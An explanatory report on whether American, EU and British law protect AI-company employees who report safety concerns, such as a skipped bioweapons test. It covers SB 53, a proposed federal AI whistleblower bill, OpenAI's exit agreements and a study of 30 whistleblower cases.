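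Data on how staff use a channel would help, but the number of reports is easy to misread. A company with two reports a year may be unusually safe, or its staff may be afraid to report. A high number is not necessarily a bad sign either. AIWI cites a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines. The reports may not have prevented the fines, though, because companies that encourage reporting may also be better run in other ways.

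A more useful figure would be the share of employees who still work at the company a year after reporting a safety concern. Suppose 40 employees filed reports in a year and 28 of them, or 70%, were still there twelve months later. If 90% of colleagues in similar jobs had stayed, the difference would be a reason to investigate, even though some of those who reported may have been planning to leave anyway. The company could not calculate this for anonymous reports, but it could publish the figure for the rest without revealing a name or a trade secret.

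## What the law protects, and whom staff may tell

A company's policy on raising concerns seldom gives staff rights they can enforce in court, so a researcher who fears punishment also needs to know the law. American law gives fairly good protection to people who report lawbreaking to the government. It gives much less to people who report a danger that breaks no law, and almost none to private-sector staff who tell a journalist about such a danger.

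Suppose Hanna, the invented researcher, works in California for a private AI company with annual revenue above $500 million. She learns that her managers released a new model after skipping a test of whether it helps with biological weapons. The test was part of an internal plan, but the company had not promised it publicly and no law required it. Her contracts forbid her to reveal confidential information or criticise the company.

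The table shows whether each law would stop the company from punishing her for speaking, depending on whom she tells. The last three rows apply if she works in the place named.

| Law | Manager | Regulator | Outside expert | Journalist | A contract that forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal labour law | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom | Unlawful where it restricts talk about working conditions |
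| Federal securities law | Only at a listed company that may have misled investors | Only if the company may have misled investors | No | No | Cannot block reports to the securities regulator |
| California's general law | No | No | No | No | Stands, because nobody broke the law |
| California's SB 53 | If the danger is catastrophic | If the danger is catastrophic | No | No | The company may not make or enforce it against these reports |
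| Proposed federal AI bill | If the danger is substantial and the company responded badly | Same | No | No | Cannot remove these rights |
| New York's general law | If the danger is substantial | Same, usually after telling the employer | No | No | Unlikely to hold against these reports |
| EU directive | Only for a breach of EU law | Same | As a last resort | As a last resort | Cannot remove these rights |
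| British law | If someone's safety is likely to be in danger | Same, if the regulator is on an official list | As a last resort | As a last resort | Void for these reports |

### Labour law and severance terms

The National Labor Relations Act protects staff who act together over pay and working conditions. In February 2023 the board that enforces it ruled that McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, had broken the law merely by offering 11 workers severance in return for broad promises of confidentiality and non-disparagement. A labour judge later applied the same principle to Meta's 2022 layoff agreements.

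The ruling has since weakened. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in 2024 without endorsing all of the board's reasoning, and in February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance that had interpreted the ruling broadly. The ruling still stood at the start of 2026, but a new board majority could overturn it.

Even at its strongest, the Act's protection would do little for Hanna. The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others. A researcher who leads a small team may count as a supervisor, so many of the people who would know about a skipped test may have no protection.

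The subject of her warning also weakens her case. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. A warning that a model is dangerous looks much like those leaflets. Hanna would have a better argument if she and her colleagues complained that impossible deadlines had left them no time for testing, because deadlines are a working condition. They could make that complaint to a journalist, but the Act probably would not protect them if they also handed over confidential test plans.

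### The July 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements

Securities law is stricter about silence clauses. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can break the rule with a contract that never stopped anyone from reporting. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy technology company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

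In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under this rule. They alleged that its agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the financial awards Congress had created for whistleblowers. They also said the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC. They wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected such reports and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

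The exit papers Vox published two months earlier only partly support the complaint. They allowed departing staff to give information to government agencies, and they made staff waive money from OpenAI, not SEC awards, which the agency pays from its own fund. The allegation about consent may therefore rest on other documents, such as the agreements staff signed when they joined. No SEC action against OpenAI over the complaint has become public.

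The rule covers securities violations, so it helps Hanna only if the skipped test matters to investors. If her company had told investors that it tests every model for biological risks before release, she could report a possibly misleading statement to the SEC, and no contract could stop her. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect staff of listed companies. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, it applies when a disclosure concerns securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. The Act also covers reports to managers. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026. OpenAI's staff do not yet have it because the company has not listed.

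### Trade secrets and the government

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which Katyal points to, protects a person from liability for trade-secret theft if they reveal the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employer that doesn't include notice of this immunity in its confidentiality agreements cannot recover certain damages if it later sues the employee.

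Hanna cannot safely rely on it, because she doesn't suspect a violation. If she did, it would cover a confidential report to a prosecutor but not an email to METR or a newspaper. It also doesn't protect her job. A company could accept that she had not stolen a secret and still dismiss her, unless another law forbade that.

### California's general limits on silence clauses

California has gone further than most states in limiting what employers can stop people from saying. Its Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, requires any non-disparagement clause in an employment or exit agreement to leave the employee free to discuss unlawful acts in the workplace. The employer must also give a departing employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer. That requirement is modest, and OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have met it.

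California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, forbids retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. They may report to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The law covers every industry, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies two weaknesses for AI staff. The law leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models, and it does not protect reports of a danger that breaks no law.

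So neither law protects Hanna, and her non-disparagement clause probably remains enforceable. A judge might refuse, on public policy grounds, to punish her for a truthful warning, but she would find out only if she were sued.

### What SB 53 changed

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, was meant to close some of this gap. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are classed as "large" and have more duties. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer and xAI as a smaller one. That count depended on what companies had disclosed about their training, and the true number is probably higher now.

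The most useful change for staff is that large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If Hanna's company had promised the biological weapons test in its framework, skipping it would break state law. Any employee could then report the skipped test to a manager or a government agency under section 1102.5 without showing that the model was dangerous. Employees could also report the company if it had published a materially false statement that it had run the test, although California Assembly analysts noted that late amendments exempted statements made reasonably and in good faith.

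This gives companies an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, because the more precisely a framework describes a test, the easier it is for an employee to report that someone skipped it.

In the original example the company promised nothing, so Hanna needs the part of SB 53 that deals with danger. It covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines that risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

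The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Hanna's worry fits the first. A colleague who feared that criminals would direct the model to shut down hospitals could not rely on this part of the law, however many patients might die, because a human would be overseeing the attack.

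### Reporting under SB 53

If Hanna meets these conditions, she may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate. The statute, as published by FindLaw, forbids the company from making or enforcing a contract that prevents such a report. It does not protect her if she goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

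Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share each report with directors and officers every quarter, except any who are accused in that report. Under its policy, OpenAI promises only to say when it has finished reviewing a safety concern, so the monthly updates are an improvement for reports that qualify.

An employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that someone who is sincere but has thin evidence can use the channel properly and still have no claim under this section if the company identifies and punishes her.

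The rules on proof are more generous. Once Hanna shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to.

The fine for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, at most 0.002% of a large developer's revenue. Having to pay damages and the employee's legal costs is more likely to deter a company. It is also unclear what a report would achieve. LawAI observes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law, and that the state emergency office, which receives companies' incident reports, lacks clear power to make the companies change anything.

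One critic told the San Francisco Public Press, in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, that lawmakers had "winnowed down" the protections to certain people and certain threats. The law's drafters also removed contractors from its protections during the final amendments. The word "illusion" goes too far, since the framework duties create new violations that every employee can report. It better describes Hanna's position, because she has to predict how large a disaster would be before she knows whether she may mention it.

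### New York and the meaning of "substantial and specific danger"

New York's general whistleblower law suits Hanna better. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and it protects reports of lawbreaking and of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety." LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. Hanna could tell a manager, or she could go to a public body after making a good-faith effort to tell her employer. She could skip that effort in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent.

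New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section like the one in SB 53. But it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and employees will be able to report failures to do so under the state's general whistleblower law.

Federal law has for decades protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", and judges consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. Teresa Chambers, who led the United States Park Police, lost her job after telling *The Washington Post* that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. She won reinstatement in 2011, after years of litigation over whether the danger she described was specific enough. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its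 First Try*, stress that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe.

A skipped test is a hard case under this standard, because the model might have passed. Suppose Hanna thinks there is a 5% chance that it gives serious help with a weapon and, if it does, a 2% chance that someone will use that help within a year to kill 1,000 people. The chance of an attack is:

> 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

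An aviation engineer would consider that risk intolerable, but a judge used to understaffed parks might call it speculation. Hanna's position would be much stronger if the previous model had almost failed the same test, because she could then point to a result rather than an estimate.

SB 53 adds to this difficulty by setting a threshold for harm. Hanna's 1,000 deaths would meet it, but a 50% chance of an accident that killed 40 people would not, although the expected number of deaths would be 20 times higher. There is no obvious reason for the state to want reports of the first danger but not the second.

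### The proposed federal law

Congress has often passed whistleblower laws for particular industries. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists nuclear energy in 1978 and, later, airlines. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a similar bill for AI in May 2025. Senator Chris Coons, one of its Democratic sponsors, argued that technology companies know much more about the harms of their products than regulators and the public do (Office of Sen. Coons (2025)).

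The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a supervisor, a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress. They could report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, and any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force disputes over them into arbitration. LawAI judged that the bill met almost all of its criteria for a good AI whistleblower law.

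Under the bill, someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. The bill also forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which might stop a company from excluding a former researcher from a share sale for making a report. This would be useful to OpenAI's former staff, but no court has interpreted the phrase.

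Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want to change it in several places that would affect Hanna.

- **The company's response.** She would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had dealt with it badly. Her managers could say that they had discussed the skipped test and judged the risk acceptable. Gitau and colleagues would delete the requirement, which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains.
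- **Equity.** The bill doubles back pay without saying whether that includes shares. If Hanna earned $300,000 a year and won after twelve months, she would receive $600,000 for lost salary. In that year another 1,200 of her shares, worth $120,000, would have vested. Counting them would raise the award to $840,000.
- **Visas.** Many AI researchers can stay in the United States only while their employer sponsors them, and the bill does not mention immigration status.
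- **State law.** A report that a company had broken SB 53 would not count as a report of a federal violation.
- **Evaluators.** Someone at an independent testing group works for that group and not for the AI company, so the bill may not protect them from it.

The last gap seems the most serious because so much now depends on outside evaluators. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal safe harbours for evaluators in their 2025 report to California's governor, but SB 53 does not protect evaluators from retaliation.

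The bill would also leave silence clauses that look unlawful in people's contracts. Hanna's NDA could not be used against her after a protected report, but she might never make the report if she believed its terms were binding. Gitau and colleagues propose copying the SEC's rule and making it illegal to impose such a clause. This is the better approach for agreements like OpenAI's, which worked mainly because people were afraid of them and never tested them in court.

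### Whether the bill should protect public warnings

Hanna would lose the bill's protection if she went to the press. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure, except of classified information, when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They describe such protection as unprecedented in the United States.

For private companies that is roughly right, but federal employees already have something similar. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off some flights during a hijacking alert. The government fired him, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the law protected his disclosure, because no statute had specifically prohibited it. A government safety researcher who learned about a skipped test might therefore be freer than Hanna to tell a journalist.

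### Where the federal proposals stand

BillTrack50 (2025) lists no action on the bill after its referral to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of a vote.

In July, Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The House passed its own version on 22 July (Campbell, 2026, *GOP Rep. Called Israeli–U.S. Defense Tech Integration "Dangerous"*), but Grassley and Coons had offered their amendment to the Senate version. By early December 2026, neither the original bill nor the amendment was known to have become law.

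A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would protect less. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, it covers employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law. The draft would also require large developers to follow their published frameworks, so breaking one would be such a violation. Hanna could report a broken promise to run the test, but the summary mentions no protection for reporting a danger that involves no violation.

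For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. That could remove SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger, but general whistleblower laws like New York's would still apply. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the draft the best federal framework for advanced AI so far, but harmful overall as written because it overrides so much state law.

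In July its sponsors turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act. The announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), lists audits, incident reports and a uniform national standard, but not whistleblower protection. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill pending in a House committee.

### The European Union

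The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider group than American law does, including contractors, shareholders, former staff, people who help a whistleblower, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Whistleblowers can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. They can also go public in the limited circumstances that OpenAI describes in the European appendix to its policy. No contract can waive these rights, and someone who breaks an NDA is not liable if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of EU law.

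The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

The directive applies only to breaches of EU law, so it would not cover Hanna's example as it stands. But the AI Act makes companies evaluate and reduce the major risks of their most capable models, and a breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. A company that sells its model in Europe and skips a biological weapons test would have trouble arguing that this was not reportable. A researcher in Paris could use this protection, but one in San Francisco would probably struggle to get a European court to protect her job in California, though she could send the same report to the AI Office.

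### Britain and the November 2026 proposal

In British law, a disclosure can be protected even if it does not reveal lawbreaking. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can report information that she reasonably believes shows that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", if she also reasonably believes that the report is in the public interest. Any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure is void.

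The word "likely" is a problem for Hanna, because an employment tribunal may take it to mean more probable than not, and her estimate was 1 in 1,000. She could answer that people are in danger as soon as a company exposes them to a serious risk, whether or not anyone is hurt. That argument is reasonable, but she would be risking her career by relying on it.

In Britain, an AI safety worker can report a concern to her employer or to a regulator on an official list, though Britain has no general AI regulator. To tell an outside expert or a journalist, she must believe the information is substantially true, act reasonably and not for personal gain, and normally either have already raised the matter or have good reason to fear punishment or a cover-up. The conditions are looser for an exceptionally serious failure.

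Google therefore cannot use the clause in some of Google DeepMind's London contracts to stop a researcher from making a protected disclosure that managers skipped a dangerous test. But the law protects information, not opinions, so the clause could still cover a former employee who said only that Google's safety policy was too weak. Researchers who report a specific fact have more protection than those who make a general criticism, even though the fact is more likely to be confidential.

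In late November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak to anyone they choose, even if they have signed an NDA. In that year's Orwell lecture, the Meta whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams welcomed the promise but wanted it to cover agreements people had already signed. She also called for protection for AI insiders, saying, "The people who know are on the inside" (Bot Mutiny, *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective*, 2026, summarising a *Guardian* report). Burnham's proposal, as reported, would not help Hanna, who is not a victim of harassment or crime.

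### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks at how whistleblowing has gone in other industries. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American support group. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. For each one, they collected 58 pieces of information from news reports, interviews and academic work, giving ranges where the evidence was incomplete.

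| Finding | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower worked for the organisation | At least 90% |
| First report went to someone outside | 50% |
| Last report went to someone outside | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Also had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

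The move from internal to external reporting fits how most of these laws work, with managers told first and the public last. It also suggests that the early steps often fail, though a sample of famous cases exaggerates how often. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they studied only well-known cases in which someone spoke up, so their study cannot show how many others kept quiet or what would have persuaded them to talk.

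The retaliation figure, 17 of 30 cases, is also uncertain. Even if the cases were a fair sample of all whistleblowers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 73%. The sample may also overstate retaliation, because whistleblowers who are dismissed may be more likely to become famous. The study is still good evidence that retaliation is common enough to worry a sensible person, including in industries that had whistleblower laws.

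Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated office for AI that would accept anonymous reports, advise people who are unsure whether they have a case, and pay whistleblowers a share of any fine. The SEC pays 10–30%. At that rate, the reward for a report leading to SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be $100,000 to $300,000. Hanna could lose $180,000 of unvested shares as well as her salary, so the reward would hardly cover her losses unless the fines were much larger.

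### Objections to wider protection

Companies most often object that wider protection will expose their secrets. This objection has some merit when applied to disclosures to the press, because nobody can withdraw a published training method. It is much weaker against the laws that exist or are close to passing in the United States, which protect only reports to managers and government bodies, who can keep them private. Governments do suffer leaks and break-ins, so an agency that receives details of a biological weapons test needs enough funding for good security, but this risk is a poor reason to punish the person who reported to it.

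Some disclosures to the press have also been worth the breach of confidence. Katyal gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who risked being sued under his NDAs to reveal how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. Federal inquiries followed his disclosure.

False alarms are a bigger worry in AI than in accounting, because experts disagree about which risks are real. Every law described here protects people who turn out to be wrong, if their belief was reasonable. Without that rule, Hanna would have to prove that the model was dangerous before reporting that nobody had checked. Beri and Baker argue that false reports do little harm if officials can recognise them. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and rewarded 47 people.

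However, the government needs staff to sort these reports. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 people handle the SEC's tips, which works out at 500 to 830 each. Few officials can judge whether a skipped biological weapons test matters, and an office that took six months to decide would be useless if the company had already released the model. The value of wider protection depends heavily on whether the government hires people who understand the reports.

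Employers also fear that staff will misuse the law in ordinary disputes. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could file a safety report and then call the dismissal retaliation. A California rule signed in 2023 and in force since January 2024 increases this risk. It treats punishment within 90 days of a protected report as retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. Gitau and colleagues want the same rule in the federal bill.

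Suppose a company with 2,000 employees dismisses 40 of them (2%) for good reasons every 90 days, and 50 employees file safety reports in that time. By coincidence alone, the company would dismiss about one of those 50 and have to explain why. If ten of the 40 had filed reports to protect themselves, it would have to explain about ten more dismissals. This would be a burden, but a company that had recorded an employee's poor work before the report could usually give the explanation. The rule would be hardest on employers that start keeping such records only after someone complains.
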